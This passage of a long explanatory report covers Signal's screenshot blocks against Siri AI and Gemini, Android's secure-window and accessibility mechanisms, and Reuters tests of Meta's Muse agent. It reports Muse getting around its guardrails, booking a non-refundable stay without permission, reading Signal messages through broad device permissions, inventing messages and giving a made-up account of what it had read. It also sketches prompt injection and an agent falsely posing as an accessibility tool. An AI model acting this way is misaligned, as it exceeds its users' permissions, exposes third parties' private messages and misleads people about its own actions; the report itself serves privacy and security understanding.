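Ben might save the address as a screenshot instead, pausing the block for ten minutes to do so. During the pause, Siri can also read the chat, because the setting controls capture in general and cannot allow only Ben's screenshots. If he pauses the setting rather than switching it off, he doesn't have to remember to turn it back on.

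### The secure-window flag on Android

An Android app can set a flag, FLAG_SECURE, on any of its windows. According to Google's Android Developers page *Secure sensitive activities*, Android then blocks screenshots of the window and does not show it on displays that are not secure. Signal's Screen security setting puts this flag on the app's windows. One effect is that Signal's contents go blank in the phone's list of recent apps, according to Android Central's *How to enable Screen Security to prevent Signal previews from showing up*.

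Financial apps often use the flag on screens with card or account numbers. Elsewhere, security testers have tended to treat it as optional. Pen Test Partners' *android ai ux is great until it leaks your data* is a tester's account of changing their mind because of Circle to Search. The tester had generally not counted a missing flag as a vulnerability unless the app was sensitive or the flag was required. On phones such as the Pixel 8, a long press on the home button or the bar at the bottom of the screen opens a Gemini overlay, which picks out items on the screen that the user can act on.

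Android's source code gives some evidence that the flag blocks more than the screenshot buttons. Adam He's change, *Integrate content capture with FLAG_SECURE*, connected the flag to content capture, a system service that collects what apps display while people use them. In one of the change's tests, the flag disables the service. Robin Lee's later change, *SurfaceView reports setSecure in AssistStructure*, lets assistants identify parts of the screen "where the screenshot will be blank". It applies to one type of screen element, not whole windows, but it shows that Android's developers expect assistants to receive blank areas where an app has protected its content.

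Access to the text on the screen is separate from access to its image. CommonsWare, a publisher of guides for Android programmers, reported in *FLAG_SECURE and Android O Autofill* (2017) that the flag also kept information from the Assist API, which gives assistants an app's content, though the article said its author had not tested this recently. It also found that the flag had no effect on autofill services, the programs that fill in passwords and forms.

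The flag covers only the window it is attached to. CommonsWare's *PSA* (2016) found that Android did not apply it to certain drop-down lists, menus and brief pop-up notices, even when the app had protected the main window, so their contents leaked into screenshots and to assistants. A menu in Signal is more likely to contain commands than messages, so a leak would usually reveal little, and Google may have fixed the problem in the ten years since. Even so, an app's developers have to check each kind of window separately.

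### How Signal notices an assistant

When someone calls up an assistant on Android, the system opens a session for it on top of the current app. The e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, publishes a copy of the code that defines these sessions. The code has one option for including data from the app in a session and another for including a screenshot, and both can be used together. These options closely match the two switches in Gemini's settings, "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot".

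The same code includes a function named onProvideAssistContent. Android runs it inside the open app so the app can supply material for the assistant. A developer can also use a function like this to detect an assistant's request for content, since Android should run it only when there is one.

This would be a natural way for Signal to detect Gemini, but anoni.net reports only that the app detects an assistant's request to read the screen. It doesn't specify which event Signal listens for, and that affects which tools trigger the block. Lee's change lists Assistant, Contextual Search and autofill as separate services, and Contextual Search appears to be Android's internal name for features like Circle to Search. If Signal listens only for assistant sessions, a user might be able to circle part of a chat without triggering the block.

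The main text of Whittaker's post does not list the Android versions on which detection works. A user who never sees the prompt therefore can't tell whether no assistant has tried to read Signal or Signal failed to detect an attempt.

### The prompt and the 90 days

If Ben responds to Signal's prompt by turning Screen security back off, the code keeps the prompt from appearing again for 90 days, according to anoni.net.

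The article does not explain what happens if Ben calls up Gemini again during that time. Signal may leave Screen security off, in which case one tap gives assistants access to his chats for about three months, or it may turn the setting back on without a prompt. The first seems more likely, because Signal says it wants to avoid disabling screenshots without telling the user.

That wish is also why Signal watches for assistants on Android instead of blocking screenshots from the start. On an iPhone, Signal can respond to each attempted screenshot with a message, which makes a permanent block easier to live with. On many Android phones it can't, so it shows a prompt once, when the block switches on.

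The approach is imperfect, because someone who accepts the block in November may have forgotten the prompt by January and may get no explanation when they try to screenshot a recipe from a chat. But a person who never opens an assistant over Signal can still take screenshots without thinking about the setting, whereas every iPhone user on iOS 27 has to deal with it the first time they try to take one.

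### Ben asks Gemini about the chat

Now suppose Ben has an Android phone on which Signal can detect Gemini. Screen context is on, and Screen security is still off because no assistant has yet tried to read Signal. He opens Ana's chat, calls up Gemini and asks for directions to the meeting.

1. Android opens a session for Gemini over the chat. Gemini can receive the text on the screen, a screenshot or both.
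2. Signal detects the request and turns on Screen security, which marks its window as secure.
3. Any later screenshot of the window is blank. If the flag still works on the Assist API as CommonsWare described, Gemini gets no text from it either.
4. Ben can still read the chat. He sees Signal's prompt and can keep the block or turn it off.

It is unclear what Gemini receives between the first step and the second. Whittaker writes that Signal blocks capture "when AI assistants attempt to capture screen data on Android", which could mean that Signal stops the first attempt or that the first attempt triggers a block on the next one. anoni.net's account of the code does not show which reading is correct.

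The answer could differ for text and images. Android collects the text from inside the app, so Signal might be able to hold it back before it reaches Gemini. But Android takes the screenshot itself, and could finish before the flag takes effect. Signal probably has little time, since an overlay that suggests actions based on what's on the screen has to examine the screen almost as soon as the overlay opens.

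If the first capture does get through, it contains Ana's address and any other messages visible at that moment, but not the rest of the conversation. Ben's next request would return a blank window. The leak would be minor for many chats, but a single capture could expose a journalist's source if the source's name were on the screen.

Ben can avoid the uncertain first moment by turning on Screen security himself in advance, since anoni.net confirms that the automatic block uses the same setting. No published account suggests that Signal would tell Ana whether he has done so.

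### How Block Siri AI differs from Excluded Apps

Signal's Block Siri AI setting blocks screen capture in general, including Ben's own, so its name describes its purpose better than its mechanism. Apple's Excluded Apps list still allows ordinary screenshots, but each user has to add Signal to it. Signal, by contrast, can turn on Block Siri AI for everyone through an update.

Excluded Apps also stops Siri from reading messages aloud or answering them. A screenshot block has no obvious effect on those functions, which don't depend on a picture of the screen. Unlike Excluded Apps, the Block Siri AI setting also stops other programs from recording the display.

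Signal's Block Siri AI setting and Apple's Excluded Apps setting do not conflict, so an iPhone user can turn on both. Someone who wants to take screenshots could instead add Signal to Excluded Apps and then turn Block Siri AI off. Siri AI should still be unable to read the chats if Apple's setting works as described. Signal does not recommend this on iPhones, but it gives similar advice for the Mac, where it has no block of its own.

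### What the code can show

Signal's code is good evidence of what the app requests from the phone. A reader can use it to check whether a setting exists, what triggers it, whether it is on by default, and how long Signal waits before showing a prompt again. That wait is 90 days, which the main text of Whittaker's post doesn't mention. If Signal later shortened the wait or dropped the automatic block, the change would appear in the code's public history.

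This evidence applies to the app on people's phones only if Signal built that app from the published code. Signal has long given Android users instructions for checking this. Checking is much harder on iPhones, because Apple's store distributes apps in a form that outsiders can't easily match to the source code.

Signal's code shows that the app asks for its window to be left out of captures, but not how the operating system handles that request. Apple does not publish the relevant parts of iOS, so an outsider has to trust Apple, or run a test, to know that Siri AI also gets a blank picture. Apple could exempt Siri AI in a later update without any change to Signal's code.

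Much of Android is open source, so outsiders can read He's and Lee's changes. But phone makers alter Android before they ship it, and Google does not publish the Gemini app's code. The public code therefore shows how Android is supposed to treat a secure window, but not necessarily how a particular Samsung phone treats one when its owner opens Gemini. Similarly, it does not settle the question of the first capture for a given phone. Someone would have to test that by opening Gemini over a chat with Screen security off and checking whether Gemini has access to the message's contents.

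## Tests and reports of AI agents reading private messages

On 18 November 2026, two days before Signal's announcement, Reuters published a test in which people asked Meta's AI agent, Muse, to read Signal messages on several devices. The test shows how an agent can obtain encrypted messages through permissions that its users may not remember granting. Because users install Muse themselves, the test does not establish what Siri AI or Gemini can read. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports both the test and complaints that Meta employees had posted inside the company.

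### What Muse can reach

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, as a separate app and inside WhatsApp. At the launch, Paul wrote that it could send emails, sell a car and book travel for a person. Users choose which services it may work with, such as email, calendar or payments, and can disconnect them at any time. Each user's agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, and can keep working while the user does something else.

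Messages that Muse reads on a phone therefore probably travel to that machine. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta was working on a confidential version that would prevent the company from seeing what happens in the user's virtual workspace, and hoped to release it by the end of the year. This suggests that Meta can see into the workspace in the current version.

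Users connect services through a tool called Connector, but during setup Muse also requests permissions on the device itself. These include notification access on Android, and accessibility and screen recording on a Mac. Such permissions are much broader than a connection to one service. Notification access, for example, covers every app, including Signal.

As a safeguard, Meta built a separate system called Sentinel, which decides whether Muse may carry out an action, must ask the user first, or may not do it. Axios describes Sentinel as controlling access to the internet and connected services, so it is unclear whether it also checks what Muse reads in notifications. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start to do so by reflex.

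Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Even so, in the week of the launch, an employee reported that an agent had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's iCloud photos. The agent had been asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party.

By mid-November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and about a quarter of account holders were using it daily. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported in October, based on internal instructions, that Muse maps its users' contacts, including those who don't use it. If Ben used Muse, it could keep a record of Ana.

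### What Meta's employees reported

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse doing things its users did not want. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

One employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague had been just as surprised by messages about apps he had not connected. He replied that he had found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

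Other posts described stranger behaviour. Muse gave an employee the balances of two bank accounts during a chat about weather and tides for fishing, though he had never discussed banking with it. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission and offered to message a seller about a coffee table mentioned in a conversation the user did not recognise. Employees feared that it was mixing up accounts and showing them other people's data.

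Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to respond by making up messages, often about worrying subjects such as money and security. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, writes that the random messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" (content invented by an AI model), but Paul reports this only as Meta's explanation for many of the messages, not all of them.

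The employee who described the reminder about the sister complained about Muse's access, not about a false message as with the bank balances. Her colleague had also identified a way for Muse to get the text. But these were two employees' accounts of their own phones, and Reuters set out to check whether other people could get the same result.

### The test with Signal and the AI Now Institute

Reuters described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. It then worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

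On an Android phone, Muse used its notification access to get the messages' text. It did not go through Connector, so nobody had to connect Signal. This matches what the two employees described.

On an Apple laptop, Muse obtained message text by combining the accessibility and screenshot tools. This method potentially gives an agent more access than notifications, which usually contain only new messages. With the accessibility permission, an agent might be able to open Signal, move between conversations and capture each one. The reported result is only that Muse read messages when the testers asked it to.

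The same requests failed on an iPhone. Signal had not yet announced its block, and the most likely reason is that iOS gives ordinary apps no general permission to read other apps' screens or notifications. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) cautions that the result applies to the testers' setup and may not hold on every later device or version.

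Paul refers to one Android phone and one Apple laptop, and does not give the number of attempts. This matters less for the two successes, because one success is enough to show that Muse can read Signal messages on a given system. A few failed requests on an iPhone are weaker evidence that it cannot, since different wording or a later version of Muse might work.

The test also differed from the incident that inspired it because the testers told Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee received her reminder without asking for anything. The testers confirmed that Muse had access, but not how often it uses that access on its own. Paul writes that the results indicated an ongoing problem that could be affecting others. This is a fair conclusion about access, but probably only Meta has the data to count the people affected.

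Signal had a stake in the result, because it competes with Meta's WhatsApp and was about to announce its own measures against AI agents. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, so it was not fully independent of Signal. The basic finding is still fairly secure, because Reuters worked on the test with both organizations and published the result under its own name, and Meta does not deny in its published replies that Muse can read Signal messages. Meta argues that users have given Muse permission to do so.

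### Meta's replies and the question of consent

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts described the examples as "isolated incidents". Roberts said Muse needs to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can access other apps only through permissions they explicitly grant.

Meta also said in the reply that Ma reports that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that this option is not specific to Muse. It said Mac users have to grant accessibility and screen recording permissions, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. The company added that its employees have versions of Muse with some functions that the public versions lack.

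This last point might explain why one employee found notification access switched on by default. It explains the test less convincingly, unless staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute also had an internal version. Android normally requires users to approve notification access, so Meta is probably right that the public agrees to it at some point. The employee who got the reminder may also have been telling the truth when she said she did not remember being asked. People setting up a new app often go through several such requests in a row, and Meta's own executives had worried that users would approve them by reflex.

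Agreeing to notification access during setup is also different from deciding to let an agent read one's Signal messages. Paul writes that Muse used its permissions "in ways a user might not anticipate". On the social network Mastodon, Waldvogel (2026) quoted another passage of the investigation, in which Reuters concludes that Meta interprets users' permissions broadly. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* similarly warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once people give them access to a large amount of personal data.

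Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, which is a heavy burden if they don't know which messages it can read. As with Recall, Ben can let Muse read Ana's messages without her approval.

Unprompted reminders about Signal messages may well be "isolated incidents", since the investigation describes only one. But the access to messages that made them possible does not look isolated, because testers from outside Meta reproduced it on two operating systems.

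### Jason Aten's complaint and Manton Reece's test

In an earlier dispute, in September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., accused Muse of reading private chats in Apple's Messages app on his Mac without permission. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) repeated the accusation in stronger terms, stating that Muse uploaded past and present messages to Meta's cloud even after explicit instructions not to. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, responded that the company did not believe Muse had done this without the user's consent.

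*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a test of whether the accusation was technically possible. Reece develops Micro.blog, whose Mac app, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that confines an app mostly to its own files. The Messages app keeps its chats in a database on the Mac. Reece added code to Micro.blog that tried to open this database, and macOS blocked the attempt. An app can read the file only if the user has granted it a permission called Full Disk Access.

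Reece then tested whether an app without Full Disk Access could read the database by controlling another program that has it, such as Terminal, which runs typed commands. This time macOS displayed a request for permission to control Terminal. Reece thought Aten would have noticed such a request.

From these two attempts, Reece was "pretty confident" that Muse does not read the Messages database without permission. The test supports that conclusion well, and anyone with a Mac and some programming skill could repeat it. But it tested only file access. The Reuters testers later found that Muse could read Signal messages on a Mac with the accessibility and screenshot tools, which let an agent read messages without the database.

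This suggests that both sides could be partly right. Aten may have approved accessibility and screen recording during setup without expecting Muse to read his messages, and Muse may then have read them from the screen. Meta could call that consent, and Aten could reasonably disagree. This is only conjecture, because the later test involved a different app on someone else's computer.

According to Reece, Muse first explained its behaviour by claiming to have read Aten's notifications, which was clearly a hallucination. Reece writes that it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Because agents can invent such explanations, testers cannot rely on what an agent says it has read and need to compare its answer with the actual message.

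### Apple's change to macOS and other companies' barriers

In the week of the Reuters investigation, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. Paul reports that the change came after Aten's accusation. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricted the accessibility route on Macs and added permissions specifically for agents.

The Mac result therefore describes the situation before the update. Someone would have to repeat the test to learn whether Muse can still read Signal there. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple was testing more specific Mac permissions that left access in place if the user had approved it earlier. If the released version works the same way, a person who approved Muse in September has to withdraw that approval in the settings to end its access.

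Apple's update does not affect Android, where Muse used notifications. Bot Mutiny also warns against treating Signal's screenshot block as a confirmed fix for notification access.

Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents access customers' accounts and act on their behalf, and that Amazon does not allow Muse to shop on its site. These companies can refuse an agent when it contacts their servers. Signal can't do this, because an agent on the recipient's phone can read a message after Signal's servers have delivered it.

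### The investigation led by Montana

On 23 November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns consumer protection and data privacy. The announcement did not name the other states.

Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand and gave it 30 days to respond. Attorneys general use these formal requests for documents before they decide whether to sue. The office is asking how Meta uses Muse users' data, how minors use the agent and how well its age checks work. It is also asking about any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", which could include people like Ana, who appear in a user's messages but don't use Muse themselves.

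The investigation will consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. Knudsen based it on reports that Muse profiles its users and may have shown them other people's details, including bank balances. He called the allegations "troubling". The investigation does not confirm them, and Meta attributes the bank balances to hallucination. But the states can demand records that journalists cannot, and those records might show whether any of the balances belonged to real customers.

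MadRobot's account of the demand does not mention Signal, so the investigation may produce good evidence about Muse's profiles but little about how the agent reads encrypted messages.

### The evidence on Siri AI and Gemini

Signal aimed its November block at Siri AI and Gemini, but the Reuters test involved neither. Smalley and *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* both report that these assistants capture Signal chats, but they attribute the claim to Signal's own post. Whittaker's reference to months of forensic investigations shows that Signal's developers looked into the question, but it is not a test result. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which phones and software versions the developers examined, what they asked each assistant to do, and what content it received.

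The Muse results don't show what an operating-system agent can read, because such an agent has other ways to read the screen. The testers could not get Muse to read Signal on an iPhone, but Siri AI has Onscreen Awareness there. Signal may therefore still need protection from Apple's own assistant on the iPhone, even if the iPhone is the safest of the three devices against Muse.

A convincing test of Siri AI or Gemini would need to rule out guesses and made-up answers. A tester could send a message containing a random word, with notifications turned off so the assistant could not find the word there. The tester would then open the chat and ask the assistant about it, once with Signal's block off and once with it on. If the assistant repeated the word only when the block was off, the block would have worked on that phone and software version.

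Signal's new block would probably not have changed any of the three Muse results. On Android, Muse read notifications, which a screenshot block does not cover. Signal's Mac app has no block, and on the iPhone the requests had already failed. The Reuters test is good evidence for Signal's general warning about agents, but it does not show that the November measures work.

Signal announced the block two days after the Reuters story, but the story cannot have prompted the iPhone setting, because the Block Siri AI code was public by 2 November, sixteen days before Reuters published. Concern about Muse may still have influenced the wording or timing of Whittaker's post, since Signal's staff knew about the Muse tests before readers did and Aten's complaint had been public since September.

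## What the block does not stop

In the post announcing the block, Whittaker calls it an "incomplete" remedy. She says an agent could still, for example, retrieve content already on the device through the file system. Her list of the kinds of access that developers should be able to refuse also includes notifications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

The screenshot block only keeps Signal's window out of images of the screen. It doesn't stop an agent from getting the message text in another form, and it doesn't help if the same message is on an unprotected Mac or someone else's phone.

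### Files already on the device

Signal stores chat history in files on the phone or computer. An agent that could open these files might read months of conversation at once, whereas a screenshot shows only the few messages on screen.

On phones, iOS and Android keep each app's files separate through sandboxing, which should prevent a third-party agent such as Muse from opening Signal's files. Sandboxing gives less assurance against Siri AI and Gemini, because Apple and Google make both the assistants and the operating systems that enforce it. Whittaker writes only that agents could "potentially" get data this way, and gives no case in which either assistant has read Signal's files.

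Some content also leaves Signal's sandbox. If Ben saves a photo from Ana to his photo library, Siri AI may be able to use it along with his other pictures. In 2026, GitHub Security Lab described a flaw in Signal's Android app that could let an attacker copy decrypted attachments, including photos and voice notes.

Signal's desktop app has had a more serious weakness. In a public exchange with Whittaker in 2024, the security researchers Mysk wrote that any program the user ran could read the app's entire chat database without special permission, because of where the app stored it. Others had reported this to Signal in 2018, and Mysk argued that sandboxing would solve it. Signal later set out to address the problem, so the posts describe the app only as it was in 2024. Reece's test concerned the database of Apple's Messages app, which macOS protects with the Full Disk Access permission, so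 the test does not show how well Signal's files are protected now.

Agents increasingly ask for Full Disk Access. Backup programs need this permission to copy a whole disk, and agents such as Muse now use it to search documents, emails, messages and photos, according to Bergmann's *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) reported on 2 October that Apple planned additional controls because of the new risks. Pandey's *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (2026) reports that macOS 27.3 has stronger warnings before a user grants the permission. Someone who wants an agent to organise their files may still grant it.

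### Notifications, and the messages that iPhones kept

Notifications appear outside Signal's window, so the block does not cover the message text in them. Muse read message text this way on Android in the Reuters test.

A case from early 2026 showed that notification text could remain on an iPhone after the message was gone. The Hacker News (2026) recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that the FBI had extracted copies of incoming Signal messages from the iPhone of a defendant in a case about an attack on a US immigration detention centre. Signal was no longer on the phone, but iOS had saved the copies in its notification database.

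Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 26.4.2, released on 22 April, and in iOS 18.7.8 for people still on that older version. Apple wrote in *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) that "notifications marked for deletion could be unexpectedly retained on the device" and attributed this to a logging issue. Malwarebytes' *Apple fixes iOS bug that kept deleted notifications, including chat previews* (2026) concludes that iOS had kept the text longer than intended, even after messages had disappeared or the user had removed the app. Signal told users that installing the update would delete the wrongly kept notifications.

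The FBI had the phone and used forensic tools, which is very different from an assistant answering its owner's question. The case is still relevant because message text survived outside Signal even after the app was deleted. Blocking screenshots would not have prevented this, and only Apple could repair the database.

Users can keep message text out of notifications with a setting in Signal. According to The Hacker News, "Name only" leaves out the message and "No name or message" leaves out the sender as well. The notification then contains no message text for the operating system to display, store or pass to an agent. The drawback is that users have to open Signal to read the message.

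BGR's *Deleting Messages In Signal Doesn't Keep Them Private* also recommends hiding previews in Android's lock-screen settings. Those settings control what the phone displays but may not limit what an app with notification access receives, so Signal's own setting is safer. Ana can change it only on her own phone, and Ben's notifications will show her messages until he changes it on his.

### Accessibility permissions

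On Android, a program with the accessibility permission can read the text and press the buttons on another app's screen. Kalysch, Bove and Müller, computer scientists at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, explain that this access undermines the sandboxing that otherwise separates apps. Because the program receives the text itself, it may be able to read a window that appears blank in a screenshot.

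The Reuters test showed Muse using this permission on a Mac, but not whether it could do the same on Android. In December 2025, Google warned on the Android Developers Blog that malicious programs sometimes exploit these features to read passwords and financial details from the screen.

The same post describes a tool that lets an Android app hide its content from most such programs:

1. The app's developers mark part of the screen with a flag called accessibilityDataSensitive.
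2. A program with the accessibility permission tries to read that part.
3. Android checks whether the program has declared itself an accessibility tool, as a screen reader would.
4. If it hasn't, Android denies it access to the marked content. Screen readers still work.

An agent could try to get around the block by falsely declaring itself an accessibility tool. Google says that its Play store will reject such an app and that Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, will block it on users' devices. The protection therefore depends partly on Google correctly identifying genuine accessibility tools.

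Google presented the flag as an Android 16 feature, but Microsoft's programming reference *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveYes Field* lists it from API level 34 (Android 14). Android Developers recommends the flag for any screen that displays personal or financial data, and a private chat fits that description. The bank Revolut welcomed the flag as a replacement for protection it had built itself.

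It is unclear whether Signal uses the flag, since neither the main text of Whittaker's post nor anoni.net's account of the code mentions it. If Signal doesn't, adding the flag to chats could limit this route while still letting users take screenshots. This would partly meet Whittaker's request for tools against third-party agents, but only on Android. The flag would not cover notifications, and there is no evidence that it would affect Gemini, which has its own way of receiving screen content.

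Users can also withdraw an agent's accessibility permission in the phone's settings. iOS does not appear to offer ordinary apps a comparable permission.

### Macs

Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots on a Mac, because macOS protects only against continuous recording and most agents take screenshots instead. Using that protection anyway would have given users a security setting that most agents could get around.

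The missing block also affects people who mainly use Signal on a phone, because they can link the desktop app to the same account. Ben might turn on Block Siri AI on his iPhone but also have Ana's messages open on his Mac, where Siri AI can read them unless he has added Signal to Excluded Apps, a list that does not affect Muse.

Apple is separately narrowing what third-party agents can access. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) reports that Apple is splitting a broad permission, Device Control and Data Access, into two options that make it clearer what the user is allowing. Pandey reports that users can also set permissions app by app. These changes were in a beta version released on 16 November, two days before the Reuters story. They are probably the operating system change that Reuters mentioned. If so, most Mac owners did not yet have it.

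### When the block is off

When Signal fails to detect an assistant on an Android phone, the assistant can read the screen and the user gets no warning. Signal's remark about Pixel phones concerns whether the app can detect a user's attempt to take a screenshot, not whether it can detect an assistant. The remark is therefore not evidence that Pixel phones are protected from assistants or that Samsung phones aren't.

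Anyone unsure can turn on Screen security manually. Turning off Gemini's screen context also helps, because Gemini then no longer reads the chat automatically. But anoni.net notes that the user can still send Gemini the screen with "Ask about…", so a recipient can still choose to share the sender's message.

People have ordinary reasons to turn the block off, such as saving an address or keeping evidence of harassment, though Whittaker writes that doing so would "break our privacy guarantees". There are no figures on how many people have turned it off.

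### Other people's devices

Signal's block protects only the device it runs on. If Ana messages Ben, she can set the messages to disappear, which limits how long they stay in his copy of Signal, but she cannot turn on the block on his device or delete a copy that an assistant has already made.

Larger groups are at greater risk. anoni.net points out that an AI may be able to read a group's conversation if just one member has turned the protection off, uses a Mac, or has an Android phone on which Signal cannot detect the assistant.

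A calculation can illustrate this, with invented figures. Suppose that a group has ten members, including Ana. Each has a 10 percent chance of having an exposed device, meaning one on which an AI agent could read the chat, and each person's chance is independent of the others'. The chance that all ten devices are safe is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one is exposed is therefore:

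1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

If Ana makes her own device completely safe, nine others remain:

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61 percent

Ana's precautions lower the group's risk by only about four percentage points. A default can lower it much more because it affects every member's device. If it halved each member's risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one exposed device would fall to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. To get a similar result through individual choice, about five of the ten members would have to secure their devices completely.

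Many members of a group will never look for the setting, which favours Signal's decision to turn the block on by default. Even with a good default on phones, a group of ten has an exposed device if one member uses an unprotected Mac, however careful the other nine are.

In real groups, members' risks are rarely independent. Colleagues may all have Macs from the same employer, and relatives often buy the same brand of phone. Members may also share a device language. Siri AI did not support Chinese at the end of November 2026, so a group whose members all keep their devices in Chinese would face no risk from it, although other agents might still read their messages.

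In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten devices are exposed and a 90 percent chance that none is. The chance of at least one exposed device is then 10 percent, compared with 65 percent in the first calculation. But any exposure affects every member, and Ana can't lower the group's risk by securing her own phone. Defaults can create this kind of shared risk. For example, a faulty Signal update that disabled the block could expose many of the group's phones at about the same time.

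An agent on an exposed device may not have read the chat, because Ben usually has to call up Siri AI or Gemini while the conversation is on his screen. But in a busy group that lasts for years, someone will have many chances to do so.

The table shows the state of each route at the end of November 2026 if the device's owner has changed no other settings. "Closed" means the protection works without any action by the user, "narrowed" means it works only in part, and "open" means little stops an agent once it has any permissions it needs.

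| Route | iPhone with iOS 27 | Android phone | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots by the built-in assistant | Closed, if Siri AI reads the screen as a screenshot does | Narrowed: Signal blocks screenshots after detecting an assistant | Open; the user can add Signal to Excluded Apps |
| Files on the device | Narrowed by sandboxing | Narrowed by sandboxing | Open in 2024; Signal has since worked on the problem |
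| Notification text | Narrowed: Apple has repaired the storage flaw; the user can hide the text | Open; the user can hide the text | Open; the user can hide the text |
| Accessibility permission | Closed to ordinary apps, as far as is known | Open; a flag could narrow it, but Signal's use of it is unconfirmed | Open; the macOS 27.3 beta narrows it |
| Assistant that Signal fails to detect | Does not apply, because the block is always on | Open; the user can turn on Screen security | Does not apply, because there is no block |
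| Block turned off by the user | Open; Excluded Apps can still keep Siri AI out | Open; turning off screen context narrows it | Does not apply, because there is no block |
| Another person's device | Narrowed by Signal's default | Narrowed where detection works | Open unless that person excludes Signal, which stops only Siri AI |

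## The case made by Signal and privacy groups, and the replies

Most of the gaps in Signal's block lie in software that Apple, Google and Microsoft control. In the November post, Whittaker therefore argues as much about those companies' choices as about Signal's new settings. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- An app can keep messages private only if the operating system beneath it allows this.
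- AI agents in the operating system copy messages out of the app, which then has no control over them.
- Copying on one person's device exposes everyone in the conversation.
- Developers have no good way to refuse the agents access.
- Independent private apps such as Signal therefore face an "existential threat".

### Which premises hold up

The best-supported premise is that apps depend on the operating system. Whittaker compares the three main consumer systems to oceans in which apps must swim. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, warns that Signal's developers cannot protect a chat if the operating system feeds it to an AI.

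This dependence is as old as the smartphone, though. Apple and Google could have built something to read Signal's screen at any time, so a critic could say that Signal never had an independent guarantee to lose. That is a fair objection to Whittaker's wording, but there is a large practical difference between a company being able to read the screen and shipping a product that does so every day.

The evidence that agents take messages out of an app's control is stronger for Gemini than for Siri AI. Google's help pages describe an upload, whereas Apple says that many requests never leave the phone. Google has also written about what future assistants will need. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, October 2026) explains that a helpful assistant relies on personal data, which may include a "knowledge graph" linking emails, messages, calendar events and activity across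 apps. It is unclear whether this graph would include Signal messages, but it would gather information from many apps in a place that none of their developers controls.

*Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) illustrates how one member can expose a whole group with the example of a family chat that stops being private when Uncle Dieter has an AI assistant summarise it. One reply is that a recipient could always copy a message. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, copying messages into a chatbot does not strictly break end-to-end encryption. Dieter's summary fits that description because he chooses to hand over the chat. Ben's request for directions fits it less well because he means to share only one address.

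Whittaker's complaint about missing tools is accurate for developers but no longer for iPhone owners, who have had Excluded Apps since October.

These premises support the conclusion that Signal can no longer promise, by its own efforts, that a message stays within the app on each person's phone. They don't show that the app will lose its users or close, so "existential threat" suggests more than they support. Whittaker seems to mean a threat to Signal's purpose more than to its survival, because she ties it to Signal's ability to "responsibly uphold our mission". A stronger claim would need evidence of how often assistants read private chats, and nobody has published figures on that.

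### Whittaker's warnings since 2025

Others besides Signal also expected this problem. In January 2025, Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* treated message summaries and scam-call detectors as a small beginning compared with the AI agents to come. That May, Lund's post on Recall warned about agents with broad permissions.

Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, reported that Whittaker used the word "existential" at the Slush conference in November 2025. Apple released Siri AI about ten months later, so the word was at first a prediction about where the industry was heading and could not have been based on Signal's investigation of iOS 27.

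In December, Signal representatives spoke about the danger at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. The following month, hapticpaper's *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026) summarised the security side of the case Whittaker was making with Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs. An agent needs broad and lasting access to a person's accounts, messages and files to be useful. Malware that reaches the agent can then reach all of them, and so can prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In principle, a web page could trick Ben's assistant into passing on Ana's messages without Ben or the assistant's maker intending it.

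This worry is separate from concerns about Apple's or Google's own conduct, and would remain even if both companies kept every promise about the data they receive.

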